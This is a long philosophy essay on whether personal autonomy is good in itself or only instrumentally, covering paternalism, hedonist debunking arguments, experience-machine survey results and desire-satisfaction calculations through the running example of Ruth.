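# Arguments that autonomy has only instrumental value

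## What does it mean to say that autonomy has only instrumental value?

In debates about wellbeing, or what makes a life go well for the person who lives it, autonomy means directing one's life by one's own values and decisions. Many people think living this way is good in itself. Skeptics reply that it is good only for its effects, or that it is good in itself but not by enough to make up for the harm people do themselves. The dispute also matters in law and medicine, where people have to decide when, if ever, to overrule someone for her own good.

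Ruth is thirty-five and has to decide whether to stay in nursing or retrain, what to eat, and how much to save. She could decide these things herself, or a wiser parent, government agency or AI system could decide for her. Suppose she lets one of them decide and doesn't much mind the arrangement. She ends up in work that suits her, and at seventy she is healthy and has enough money to retire, whereas on her own she would have drifted, eaten badly and saved nothing. Has she lost anything by not deciding for herself?

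If she has lost nothing, then autonomy had only instrumental value for her. It was a way of getting good work, health and money, and she now has a better way. If she has lost something, we still have to ask what kind of loss it is. Her life may now go less well for her in one respect, or it may go as well as it could but somebody has still wronged her.

### Autonomy, freedom of action and the right to decide

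In *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, Darwall (2006) lists four things philosophers mean by "autonomy". A person has personal autonomy when she determines her conduct by the values she cherishes most, moral autonomy when she chooses in accord with her own moral convictions, and rational autonomy when she acts on what she believes to be the weightiest reasons. Agential autonomy is the least demanding, since it requires only that what she does be a genuine action, attributable to her as an agent. A person can have one kind of autonomy without another. If Ruth stays in nursing out of a sense of duty while the thing she cherishes most is painting, she is morally autonomous but, arguably, not personally autonomous. The argument over wellbeing concerns personal autonomy, which is what "autonomy" on its own will mean from here on. Darwall also separates the capacity for autonomy from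 its exercise. Someone may keep the capacity for years without ever using it if other people make her decisions.

Personal autonomy differs from freedom of action, which is the freedom to do what one has decided to do without interference from others. *Autonomy and Options*, a paper on what range of choice is best for people, illustrates the difference with cases. In one, a man has every psychological capacity for running his life, but someone manipulates him so thoroughly that the manipulator steers how he uses those capacities. He may be free to go wherever he likes, but he is not leading his life on his own terms. In another, taken from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a man has fallen into a pit through bad luck. Nobody has interfered with him, but he can't direct his life because he has only trivial options. Conversely, people who marry or make other binding commitments give up options, yet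 making such commitments is one of the main ways they lead their lives on their own terms.

The difference between freedom of action and personal autonomy matters for reading *Against Autonomy* (Conly 2013), which defends laws that force people to do what is good for them. Conly argues against what the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called the kernel of autonomy, the right to make one's own choices about one's body, movements, property and personal information. At one point she writes of people's "freedom of action, their autonomy" as though these were the same thing. A ban on cigarettes, which she favors, certainly takes away freedom of action. But it may not take away the personal autonomy of a smoker who values her health far more than smoking and has never managed to quit, since the ban might help her live closer to her own values. So Conly's argument doesn't require rejecting autonomy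 as broadly as the book's title suggests.

A moral right to decide is different again. Many people think a doctor must respect a patient's autonomous refusal of life-sustaining treatment even when the treatment would plainly be best for the patient. They need not think refusing does the patient any good. Darwall argues that people have a claim of this sort against each other, and that it does not depend on how much they benefit from choosing.

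An "autonomous life" can mean a life that a person autonomously chose, or one in which she goes on making her own decisions. Suppose Ruth freely signs all her decisions over to someone else at thirty-five. Her life at fifty is autonomous in the first sense but not in the second. *Autonomy and Options* raises the same puzzle about John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, who thought that Mormon women freely entered polygamous marriages and also that those marriages were a kind of slavery. The paper adopts the second sense, for the good reason that the first gives us no way to register what a person gives up after she has signed.

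### Instrumental value and the constituents of wellbeing

A thing has instrumental value when it is good because of what it brings about. The standard example is wealth, which the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) describes as valuable only as a means to something else. A constituent of wellbeing makes a life better in itself, apart from its effects. Plenty of things may be valuable in both ways, as a friendship can be part of what makes someone's life good and also get her a job.

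We can test whether something is a constituent by holding its effects fixed and asking whether its presence still makes a difference. That is why Ruth's story stipulates that the other chooses better. In ordinary life, people usually know more about their own affairs than anyone else does, and they often enjoy running them, so autonomy and its good effects occur together and it is hard to tell which we are admiring.

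Something with only instrumental value can still be very important. Insulin has only instrumental value, but people with type 1 diabetes need it to live. Followers of Jeremy Bentham, who thought that only pleasure is good in itself, can value autonomy in a similar way. Darwall points out that, on their view, people may be the best judges of what will please them, and choosing may itself be pleasant, so a right to autonomy could do a great deal of good. But all of that good would lie in the pleasure, and the same pleasure from another source would be worth just as much.

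Something can also be valuable in itself without being good for anyone in particular. *Autonomy and Options* mentions the idea that autonomy is an excellence, an ideal that few people reach and that makes a life more admirable but no better for the person living it. Someone who thinks this can agree with the skeptic that Ruth is no worse off and still regret what has become of her.

Whether autonomy is a constituent of wellbeing depends on what wellbeing is, which philosophers disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides the theories into three families, a division that goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive scheme than Parfit's, but his is adequate for the question about autonomy.

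Hedonists hold that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well. Pleasure here includes every kind of enjoyment, from the taste of a peach to the satisfaction of a long day's work. Autonomy is not itself a pleasure, so on their view it can help or harm a person only by changing how that person's life feels to them.

Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants for its own sake. This excludes most desires, since people want most things only as a means. If Ruth wants to run her own life regardless of the results, taking the decisions away from her frustrates a desire that counts. But she loses nothing when someone else runs it better if she wanted to run it only because she expected to do it well.

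Objective-list theorists hold that certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship, improve a life whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. The general theory doesn't settle whether autonomy is one of these goods. *Autonomy and Options* includes it as one good among several and treats it as "adverbial", meaning that people realize autonomy in the way they pursue other things, and few set out to achieve it. On this view, Ruth is worse off in one respect even if she neither wants nor misses autonomy, though she may still be better off overall.

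### Three skeptical theses

People who doubt the value of autonomy may be asserting any of these:

1. Autonomy is never a constituent of wellbeing.
2. Autonomy is a constituent of wellbeing, but other goods often outweigh it.
3. No right to autonomy holds whatever the cost to the person's wellbeing.

Only the first amounts to saying that autonomy has merely instrumental value for the person who has it. None of the three entails another, but writers on both sides tend to confuse them because all three can lead to the same advice about Ruth.

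Someone can deny that autonomy is ever a constituent of wellbeing and still believe in an absolute right to it. He may be a hedonist about what is good for Ruth and still think that nobody may ever push her toward it, because the right rests on something other than her good. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), Arneson even suggests that a modest view of the good makes such a right easier to believe in. If Ruth's good is just the satisfaction of whatever desires she has, perhaps it isn't so terrible to let her rights override it. Feinberg himself held roughly this position. As Arneson reads him, he thought that a person's interests depend on what she wants for its own sake, and that her right to decide always overrides her good.

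Moving from a theory of wellbeing to the denial of an absolute right to autonomy takes a further premise, usually welfarism, the view that acts and policies should be judged by their effects on wellbeing. But welfarism rules out such a right whatever the theory of wellbeing says about autonomy. Even a welfarist who ranked autonomy as the greatest good would have to give it up whenever the other goods at stake added up to more. He might support a strict ban on interference, on the ground that people who interfere usually make things worse, but the ban would be a policy for promoting wellbeing rather than a right that holds however much wellbeing is lost. Arneson reads Mill as recommending a policy of this kind.

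Suppose instead that autonomy is a constituent of well-being, but other goods often outweigh it. The right to autonomy may hold in this case too. Ruth might be better off with someone else in charge, yet it might still be wrong to put that person in charge against her will.

Someone can also reject the absolute right to autonomy while thinking that autonomy is a very important part of wellbeing. One case in which overriding a person's choice is justified is enough to reject the right. For example, a law that makes drivers wear seat belts barely limits their self-direction and may save their lives. Anyone who accepts that law for the drivers' own sake has rejected the absolute right, but can still believe that almost nothing in ordinary life outweighs autonomy.

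Whether Ruth benefits from the arrangement depends on how much weight autonomy has, but only if autonomy is a constituent of wellbeing. Suppose the other's decisions improve her work, health and savings by 10 units of wellbeing, and her occasional resentment subtracts 1. If autonomy is never a constituent, she gains 9, because the resentment counts as unpleasant but the loss of autonomy has no weight of its own. If autonomy is a constituent and losing it subtracts 4, she gains 5. If losing it subtracts 12, she ends up 3 worse off, and a defender of autonomy can say that the wiser other has made her life worse while improving everything else in it. Someone who says 4 and someone who says 12 agree about what belongs in the calculation but disagree about how much autonomy counts. A believer in an absolute right has an objection that doesn't depend on these amounts, since he would forbid the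 arrangement without Ruth's consent even if it gained her 100.

### Paternalism, hard and soft

Most of the writing on these questions is about paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) analyzes it using three conditions. One person acts paternalistically toward another when he interferes with her liberty or autonomy, does so without her consent, and does so only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good. Some cases are unclear. In an example from the entry, a wife hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. She acts for his good and without his consent, but it is not obvious that she limits his liberty or autonomy by keeping her own pills out of his reach.

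The condition about consent separates two questions that Ruth's case combines. If the manager takes over her decisions uninvited, that is paternalism, and we can ask whether it is justified. If she asks the manager to take over, it isn't paternalism, but we can still ask whether her life has lost something. A skeptic and a defender of autonomy can disagree as sharply about the second case as about the first.

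Soft paternalism overrides only choices that are not voluntary enough, while hard paternalism also overrides informed and voluntary ones. In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge. If there is no way to warn him, a soft paternalist will hold him back by force until it is clear whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist lets him cross. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes permissible to keep holding him back.

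According to Arneson, Feinberg held that the larger and less reversible the harm a person risks, the more voluntary the choice must be to count as voluntary enough. A choice can fall short because of coercion, a factual mistake, a state of mind unsuited to clear thinking, bad reasoning or haste. For example, someone who sprinkles white poison on her dinner, thinking it is salt, has not voluntarily chosen to eat poison. Depending on how high the standard is set, soft paternalism can therefore permit more interference than the bridge example suggests.

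Writers use "hard" and "soft" paternalism in more than one way. Conly observes that the terms may mark a difference in method, with hard paternalism making an action impossible (banning cigarettes) and soft paternalism only making it less attractive (taxing them). They may also mark a difference in content, where soft paternalism imposes what a person would want if informed and hard paternalism imposes what the person would not want even then. Conly argues for hard paternalism in both senses. Yet she would leave people's ultimate goals alone and correct only how they pursue them, a position best called means paternalism, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "weak" paternalism. A means paternalist can make a motorcyclist wear a helmet if he cares more about safety than convenience. If he cares more about feeling the wind in his hair, she has to find another reason or let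 him ride without a helmet.

### Who holds which thesis

Arneson argues that there is no absolute right to autonomy, though he allows that there may be a weak right that other moral reasons can outweigh. But in the same essay he writes that the good "includes autonomy as a key component", and that a life spent under other people's orders will not be a good one. So he rejects the claim that autonomy has only instrumental value. He does think that coercing someone away from something bad can sometimes leave them better off, even after counting the loss of autonomy. This is weaker than the claim that other goods *often* outweigh autonomy, and he says outright that paternalism need not be a generally desirable policy.

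Conly also denies the absolute right, since she thinks that costs and benefits alone determine when interference is acceptable. Her best-known claim, though, is that autonomy is "not valuable enough to offset what we lose" by leaving people to their own choices. This puts her nearest to those who say that other goods often outweigh it. She is not a hedonist. She writes that paternalists can value liberty "as an end in itself", and her own version of paternalism allows this because people do want, among other things, to be free. She rejects the idea that some ways of living are better for people whatever they want, so for her, whether liberty is part of a person's good depends on whether that person wants it.

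Desire-satisfaction theorists generally hold that whether autonomy is a constituent of a person's wellbeing depends on what she wants. If she wants to run her own life for its own sake, doing so is part of what makes her life go well. If she has no such desire, autonomy is only a means to other things she wants. Since plenty of people do have the desire, these theorists must say that autonomy is sometimes, but not always, more than a means.

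Hedonists, by contrast, do hold that autonomy is never a constituent of anyone's well-being. Not all utilitarians agree. Darwall takes Mill to have made personal autonomy a part of happiness itself, which would put Mill at odds with Bentham. A strict hedonist has to explain all of autonomy's value to Ruth by its effect on how her life feels to her.

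## If only pleasure makes a life good, why does autonomy seem good in itself?

Hedonists can easily say what autonomy does for Ruth, but they have more trouble explaining why so many people, including some hedonists, still feel that running one's own life matters apart from its effects.

### The hedonist reduction

Since hedonists count only pleasure and the absence of pain as good in themselves, they can credit autonomy with better choices, the enjoyment of choosing, and freedom from the resentment people would feel if someone else gave the orders. On their view, autonomy has no value beyond the pleasure these benefits bring and the pain they prevent.

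Darwall points out that, on Bentham's version of the view, neither the capacity for autonomy, nor its exercise, nor society's recognition of a right to it has value in itself.

Suppose Ruth gets 5 units of pleasure over her life from making her own decisions, and making them spares her 1 unit of resentment. A wiser person's decisions would have brought her 10 more units of pleasure from everything else, so autonomy leaves her 4 units worse off. If she chose as well as the wiser person, autonomy would leave her 6 units better off. If she found decisions a torment, it could harm her even though she chose well. So for a hedonist, the value of autonomy depends on how well a person chooses, how much they like choosing and who would choose instead, and it can be negative. A hedonist could strongly defend autonomy in a country where officials make bad decisions, and stop defending it if the officials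 improved.

Ruth can enjoy choosing as long as she believes she is the one choosing, and she will resent only the interference she notices. If someone steered her secretly and skillfully, she could therefore keep all the pleasures of autonomy and also gain the benefits of better decisions.

Mill seems to offer utilitarians a reply to this by making autonomy part of happiness. Darwall reads him as holding that autonomy is part of a distinctive kind of pleasure. Darwall cites Mill's doctrine that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, and Mill's remarks about people's sense of dignity. Ruth's satisfaction at having made her own way would then include the fact that she did make it.

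A strict hedonist probably can't accept this. If Ruth's satisfaction is of higher quality because of how it feels, then an illusion of autonomy that felt the same would be just as good, and autonomy is again only a means. If the quality comes from her really having made her own way, then something other than how her life feels has made it better, and strict hedonism is false.

### Explaining the intuition away

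Hedonists can accept that people value autonomy for itself. They can offer a debunking explanation, which explains why people hold a belief without assuming that the belief is true. If running their own lives has reliably brought people pleasure, they may have come to value autonomy for itself, whether or not it is valuable in itself.

The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick gave an early answer in *The Methods of Ethics*. He conceded that cultivated people judge knowledge, art and virtue to be good apart from the pleasure they give. But he thought people ordinarily praise such things roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce, and he found it paradoxical to suppose that people would still want freedom if they were certain it did not increase the general happiness.

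Sidgwick also held that people who aim too single-mindedly at pleasure tend to miss it. Someone who plays tennis only to enjoy herself will probably enjoy it less than someone who badly wants to win. Hedonists therefore have good hedonist reasons to want people to care about other things for their own sake. Parents who wanted Ruth to have a pleasant life might have raised her to believe that independence is good in itself, and this might have been wise even if the belief was false.

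Matthew Silverstein's "In Defense of Happiness" (2000), as summarized in Bramble's *The Experience Machine* (2016), proposes that desires grow stronger when they tend to lead to happiness and weaker when they tend to lead away from it. The desire for happiness itself is among those that weaken. Since people's intuitions about wellbeing tend to reflect their desires, they will end up with intuitions that count against hedonism even if it is true.

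Roger Crisp, who also defends hedonism in "Hedonism Reconsidered" (2006), offers an evolutionary explanation instead. As Bramble reports it, early humans who valued honesty and genuineness were harder to deceive. Those who thought accomplishment mattered in itself made better hunters, and their groups rewarded them with food and status. We may have inherited their outlook because it helped them reproduce.

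Silverstein's explanation concerns the desire to stay in touch with the real world, and Crisp's concerns authenticity and accomplishment, but both extend easily to autonomy. People who let others decide everything for them are easy to exploit. Children also learn early that they have more fun when they pick the game. Either fact could lead someone to feel that being her own master is good in itself.

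These explanations have gaps. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Lorenzo Buscicchi objects that Silverstein's explanation needs psychological hedonism, the thesis that all human motivation aims at pleasure. People who knowingly turn down a more pleasant life look like counterexamples, unless we credit them with unconscious desires for pleasure. Buscicchi accepts a weaker version, on which the pursuit of pleasure partly explains what they choose. Bramble asks how a desire for something becomes a feeling that the thing is good for people in general. For example, Ruth may badly want to run her own life without thinking that it would do her brother any good to run his. Bramble adds that he shares the anti-hedonist intuition but doubts that he has the desires said to produce it.

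The argument may also discredit beliefs that the debunkers need. Bramble asks them which intuitions about wellbeing they still trust, since a theory of wellbeing has to start from some of them. The belief that pleasure is good seems as easy to debunk as any. Animals that liked eating and hated injury left more descendants, and any that could form beliefs would have come to believe that pleasure is good and pain is bad. If we should distrust the belief that autonomy is good in itself because it arose from being useful, we should distrust this belief for the same reason.

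Hedonists can answer that we know the value of pleasure and pain more directly. A man who has burned his hand feels how bad the pain is and doesn't have to infer it. Nobody knows the value of autonomy in this way. But even if this is right, it doesn't show that nothing besides pain is bad. To rule out other goods and harms, hedonists usually rely on another intuition, which Bramble describes as the feeling that something can't benefit or harm a person unless it affects her experience. This intuition may also have a debunking explanation, because we discover most of the harms we suffer by feeling them and could easily come to think that every harm must be felt.

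The debunking explanation is best seen as a defense of hedonism. If it succeeds, the feeling that autonomy is good in itself is no longer evidence that it is, but the explanation gives us no reason to think that it isn't. Experiments in which people pay to keep control don't settle the question either, since hedonists already agree that people value control.

### The experience machine and the result machine

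In the most famous objection to hedonism, Nozick (1974, *The Experience Machine*) imagined a machine that could give someone any experience she wanted. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing that she was really writing a great novel or making a friend. She would choose her experiences from a large library, two years' worth at a time. Other people could plug in too, so she wouldn't need to stay out to look after them. Nozick expected his readers to refuse to plug in and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

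Bramble states the objection this way: if hedonism were true, plugging into Nozick's experience machine would be best for a person, but it would not be best, so hedonism is false. On this reading, Nozick's question about whether we *would* plug in is meant only to bring out an intuition about whether doing so would be good for us. Nozick explained in 1989 that he thought we want contact with reality because it matters, not the other way around.

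Some of what Nozick thought was missing from the experience machine involves autonomy. People want to do things, he wrote, and not just have the experience of doing them. In 1989 he added that someone in the machine would not choose anything freely, and that we want our choices, among other things, to be real. But the machine would also take away a person's friends, achievements and knowledge of where she is, so if she refuses to enter, we can't tell which of the losses she minds.

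A person can keep some autonomy while losing contact with reality. Bramble points out that the experience machine could improve the options its user seems to have and let her choose among them, rather than give her a fixed series of experiences. She would have false beliefs about nearly everything, but she could still choose by her own values. She might even have entered the machine because she values bliss above all else. So the experience machine mainly tests whether contact with reality matters, and only indirectly whether autonomy does.

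Nozick also imagined other machines to supply what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine would turn someone into whatever sort of person she wanted to be. A result machine would bring about in the world whatever she would have brought about, including her share of any joint project. If Ruth would have nursed four hundred patients back to health, the result machine ensures that they recover. Their recoveries are real, but Ruth doesn't seem to have brought them about herself. Nozick wrote that the most disturbing thing about the machines is "their living of our lives for us", and suggested that perhaps we want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality.

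The result machine is closer to the question about autonomy, but using it still differs from having someone else make one's decisions. It takes over Ruth's actions as well, whereas a wiser person who told her to stay in nursing would leave the nursing to her. It also produces only the results she would have produced anyway, so she has little to gain by using it. Refusing the machine therefore doesn't show that one should refuse a manager who would make one healthier and richer. Nozick also only suggests, without arguing, that the result machine would make a life worse.

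### What happened when researchers reversed the choice

Nozick was right that most people would say no to the experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the original story to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. But according to Buscicchi's survey, about a third of those who refused had rejected some stipulation of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9% said, for example, that it would be depressing to come out every two years. Philosophers are apparently no better at imagining the case as described. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misimagined it in some such way, compared with 39% of the laypeople.

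Some researchers suspect that the main problem is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. To show how strong this bias can be, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) cites experiments in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling out a survey. They could then swap for free, but only about 10% did, though around half would be expected to have received the item they liked less. Entering the experience machine means swapping one's whole life. We can test for the bias by reversing the choice, so that people are already living in the machine and must decide whether to leave.

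In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy whether they would leave an experience machine. As The Chronicle of Higher Education described the experiment, a man comes to your door and apologizes for a mix-up. He says your brain has been plugged into the machine and your whole life so far has been a computer program, then asks whether you want to be unplugged. When De Brigard told students nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to return to reality. When he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 13% did, and when he told them they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% did. In another version, he stressed that real life would be nothing like the life they knew, and 59% chose to stay in the machine.

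De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they have been experiencing, whether or not it is real. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still holds that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse to plug into the experience machine.

The experiment had only about 24 students for each version, so the 13% who chose prison were three people. Rowland (2017) notes in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that reversing the choice doesn't remove status quo bias, because the bias now favors the machine. And some reluctance to leave may not be bias. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that people who unplug lose everyone they know, and that it is rational to want to keep what one values.

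Weijers tried to design a case in which neither life was the status quo. A stranger named Boris learns that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He now has to pick one life for good, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked 77 students which choice would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on other people. About 55% chose the machine.

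That is a shift of about 40 percentage points toward the machine compared with Nozick's original story. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, attributes 16 points to removing distractions from the story, 12 to asking about a stranger instead of oneself, and only the remaining 12 to neutralizing the status quo. However, people may also feel less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own.

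The two answers don't have the same significance, though the result is often read as a narrow win for hedonism. As Rowland points out, someone can believe that contact with reality is good in itself and still choose the machine for Boris, because she thinks that so much extra pleasure matters more. De Brigard's results fit this idea, since far more students stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. It is harder to see how a hedonist could choose reality for Boris. About 45% of the students did, although they were asked what was best for him and told that the machine would be more enjoyable. Some may have misunderstood or ignored the instructions. But unless nearly all of them did, many people still reject what hedonism implies about Boris after Weijers has removed the biases he could find.

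Rowland also ran the experiment with equal pleasure in both lives, the kind of comparison between otherwise identical lives that many philosophers now prefer. Of 81 people he recruited online, 73 thought Boris should choose reality. Buscicchi objects that they had no way of answering that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that participants explained their answers, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. This is a decent reply, but it doesn't answer Buscicchi's other objection, that anyone who is less than certain that hedonism is true should choose the real life, because it might be better and they lose no pleasure by choosing it. So Rowland's result suggests that most people give reality *some* weight, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

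Later studies show that people's answers change easily with the scenario. In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of participants would accept an experience machine, while 53% would accept a pill that made their experiences more pleasant. But the pill leaves people in the real world and changes only how they feel about it, so refusing it isn't the same choice as refusing the machine.

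In 2019, Weijers reported that 58% of 140 American adults rejected a machine that would give them a more enjoyable life among simulated versions of the people they loved. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach either way. Only 32% of this group rejected the machine. Weijers concludes that relationships matter to people more than reality does. But the machine offered the same simulated company both times, so many people in the first group seem to have rejected it because they wanted to be with the real people. Life outside is lonelier in the second version, as a hedonist can point out, but the machine was already the more enjoyable option in the first, and most people still rejected it.

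Status quo bias weakens Nozick's objection because it means we can't treat the 84% as purely a judgment about wellbeing. The objection is not the decisive refutation philosophers used to think it was. Weijers thinks his improved case neither refutes nor supports theories on which only experience matters. The numbers suggest that many people care about something other than pleasure, but they don't show that these people are right.

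The studies also provide very little evidence about autonomy. The closest thing to a test is a change of wording. In 2011 Weijers told students that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 60% of 124 students chose the machine for Boris. By 2012 he had changed the story so that "it still felt like" they made such decisions, although they didn't really, and 55% chose it. If the students had cared a great deal about real self-direction, we might expect a larger drop. But these were different groups of students, the difference is small enough to be chance, and they may not have noticed one phrase in a long story.

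### The contented woman who never finds out

To isolate autonomy, we need a case in which everything else in a person's life is real. Suppose Ruth has a brother who knows her better than she knows herself. He works out what would be best for her and arranges things so that she picks it. He mentions one job and keeps quiet about another, seats her next to the right people at dinner, and brings up pensions when she is in the mood to listen. Other people influence everyone's choices, but Ruth's follow her brother's plan in every important respect. Her patients really recover, and her friends really like her. She never finds out what he did, believes that she has made her own way, and is happier than she would have been without him.

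Nozick described a more extreme case in 1989. A man is very satisfied with his life, unaware that his admirers snicker behind his back, his wife has affairs and his children detest him. Few of us would want such a life for our own children, however good it felt. Nozick's explanation was that the man wants the love and admiration to be real, as well as to take pleasure in them. Ruth has far less to complain of. Her one important mistake is about who is running her life, and some people will feel that this mistake doesn't matter.

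A strict hedonist has to agree with them. Ruth's brother has given her better decisions without taking away her enjoyment of choosing or making her resentful. She is better off because of him, and her life lacks nothing that makes a life good.

Hedonists can make this easier to accept by saying that Ruth's brother has wronged her without making her life go any worse. They can also point out that most people who secretly steer others are less wise and less kind than he is, and that secrets tend to come out. Perhaps we dislike the case because we are thinking of ordinary manipulators.

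We can test the first of these explanations by changing the story. Suppose Ruth asked her brother to steer her and to make sure she forgot asking, so he is now keeping a promise. Readers who no longer feel uncomfortable were probably objecting to how he treated her. But if something still seems to be missing from her life, we need a different explanation, and a strict hedonist can offer only the debunking one.

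Hedonists could instead revise their theory. Bramble describes a theory of Fred Feldman's on which a pleasure adds more to a person's wellbeing if she takes it in something true. Ruth's pride in having made her own way is pleasure in something false. If that pride is worth 5 units at full value and its falsity halves it, the secret steering has lowered her wellbeing by 2.5 units. The hedonist can then say that Ruth has lost something, but this seems to be the wrong loss, since a woman who took no pride in her independence would lose nothing by the same treatment. The revision also gives up the idea that made hedonism attractive, that only how a life feels can make it better or worse.

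Now suppose that Ruth, at seventy, comes across her brother's notes and is badly upset. The strict hedonist says that the discovery has harmed her and that she was fine until then. But Ruth is upset by what she has learned about the previous thirty-five years, and it seems odd to say that the only bad thing was finding out. The hedonist can reply that her distress shows only that she valued running her own life, and that people value many things for themselves which aren't good in themselves. This reply is consistent, and none of the experiments refutes it. But Ruth would have to accept that one of the things she cared about most never made any difference to how well her life was going. Desire-satisfaction theorists think she is right not to accept this, because she wanted to run her own life and didn't get to.

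## Is autonomy good only for people who want it?

Desire-satisfaction theorists can explain what Ruth lost when her brother secretly ran her life, but their theory gives autonomy no special value. It implies that she would have lost just as much if she had wanted equally badly to live by the sea and had never managed to.

### The desire-based reduction

*Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) reports that most supporters of the theory agree that the stronger a person's desire is, the more she benefits when it is fulfilled and the worse it is for her when it isn't. She doesn't have to feel satisfied, as long as what she wants actually happens. On this theory, autonomy improves a person's life if, and because, she wants it for its own sake, and in proportion to how much she wants it.

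This is a reduction because it explains the value of autonomy by the more general value of getting what one wants. It still gives autonomy more value than hedonism does, since running her own life can benefit Ruth even if it brings her no pleasure.

The main argument for the theory starts from Peter Railton's claim that whatever is good in itself for a person must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware of it. Heathwood agrees that it is hard to believe we can benefit someone by giving her things that will never interest her. He adds that desire theorists can explain why knowledge and friendship seem good for everyone, since virtually everyone wants them. The same explanation works for autonomy. It also fits common sense better than the hedonist's debunking explanation, because on this view Ruth is correct that autonomy is good for her. She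 would be mistaken only if she thought it was also good for people who don't want it.

Desire theorists disagree about whether Ruth's brother harmed her. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit's knowing. Parfit found it implausible that the stranger's recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. Heathwood (2005), in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, responds by changing the theory so that a person benefits whenever she wants something and believes she is getting it. On this version, as on hedonism, Ruth lost nothing until she found the notes. Heathwood argues that the best versions of the two theories are equivalent. But he acknowledges that some people think a spouse's affair harms us even if we never find out. Anyone who thinks so should keep the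 standard desire theory and find another answer to Parfit.

Desire theorists also disagree about which desires count. Some count the desires a person actually has, while others count those she would have if she knew and vividly appreciated all the facts, apart from facts about what is good. In Heathwood's example, a man badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. An informed-desire theorist says eating the pie isn't good for him because he wouldn't want it if he knew. An actual-desire theorist says eating it is good in itself but bad overall, because it will frustrate many of his other desires, such as his desire not to feel sick.

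Suppose Ruth wants to manage her own savings, and will lose half of them if she does. The actual-desire theorist says that managing them benefits her but losing the money harms her more. The informed-desire theorist asks whether she would still want to manage them if she could vividly imagine being poor at seventy. If she would, the two theorists agree. If she wouldn't, the informed-desire theorist concludes that managing her savings isn't good for her in itself, however much she wants to do it.

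### How much does she have to want it?

Suppose Ruth wants three things for their own sake. She wants career success with a strength of 5, health with a strength of 3, and to decide for herself with a strength of *w*. If she decides for herself, she stays healthy but her career fails. If someone wiser manages her life, she gets the career and the health but doesn't decide for herself. Adding up the desires that come true gives:

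- On her own: 3 + *w*
- Managed: 5 + 3 = 8

She does better on her own only if *w* is greater than 5, which means she wants to decide for herself more than she wants career success. Health makes no difference because she has it either way. If *w* is 2, she gets 5 on her own and 8 with a manager. If *w* is 7, she gets 10 on her own and still 8 with a manager, so the manager makes her life worse while improving her career.

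In the simple theory Heathwood sets out, frustrated desires also count against a person, each in proportion to its strength. Ruth then gets 3 + *w* − 5 on her own, and 8 − *w* with a manager. She still does better on her own only if *w* is greater than 5, but the gap between the two lives is twice as large. When *w* is 7, she gets 5 on her own and only 1 with a manager.

The example assumes that Ruth's career is sure to fail if she makes her own decisions. Suppose instead that she has a 60% chance of succeeding. Counting only satisfied desires, her expected total on her own is 3 + *w* + 3, and she does better without the manager if *w* is greater than 2. So a competent person doesn't need to care much about autonomy to be better off deciding for herself. But the more the manager can do for her, the more she has to care about autonomy for this to be true. If he could also bring about a happy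 marriage that she wants with a strength of 6 and wouldn't otherwise have, *w* would have to be greater than 11 in the original example.

We have no direct way to find out Ruth's *w*. Heathwood assumes, "perhaps somewhat brazenly," that desires have strengths we could in principle measure on a numerical scale, and he allows that people can be wrong about how strong their own desires are. On this theory, a defender of autonomy also has no grounds for telling Ruth that her *w* is too low. If she cares about her independence with a strength of 2, then it is worth 2 to her and she should accept the manager, while a twin sister who cares about it with a strength of 7 should not.

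### Wanting to do it oneself

The example treats deciding for herself as a separate desire, but many of the things people want already involve their own agency. If Ruth wants to write a novel, a manager can't satisfy that desire by having someone else write a better one and putting her name on the cover. A football fan, by contrast, may want her team to win as much as she wants anything for herself, but a win satisfies her desire whether or not she had any part in it.

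Heathwood uses the example of the football fan to argue against Mark Overvold's proposal, which counts only desires for things that could not happen unless the person existed. The proposal excludes too much, since the fan plainly benefits when her team wins. But Overvold was right that some desires are partly about the person who has them. Ruth's desire to write a novel is satisfied only if she writes it herself, whereas Overvold's test requires only that she exist.

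Career success may be like the novel. Suppose Ruth only wants a career that she has made by her own decisions. The manager can't give her one, so he can satisfy only her desire for health. She gets 3 units with him and 3 + *w* without him, so she is better off on her own if she wants to decide for herself at all. More realistically, only part of her desire might be like this. If 3 of the 5 units depend on having a good job, however she got it, and 2 on having got it by her own decisions, the manager gives her 6 units and she does better alone whenever *w* is greater than 3.

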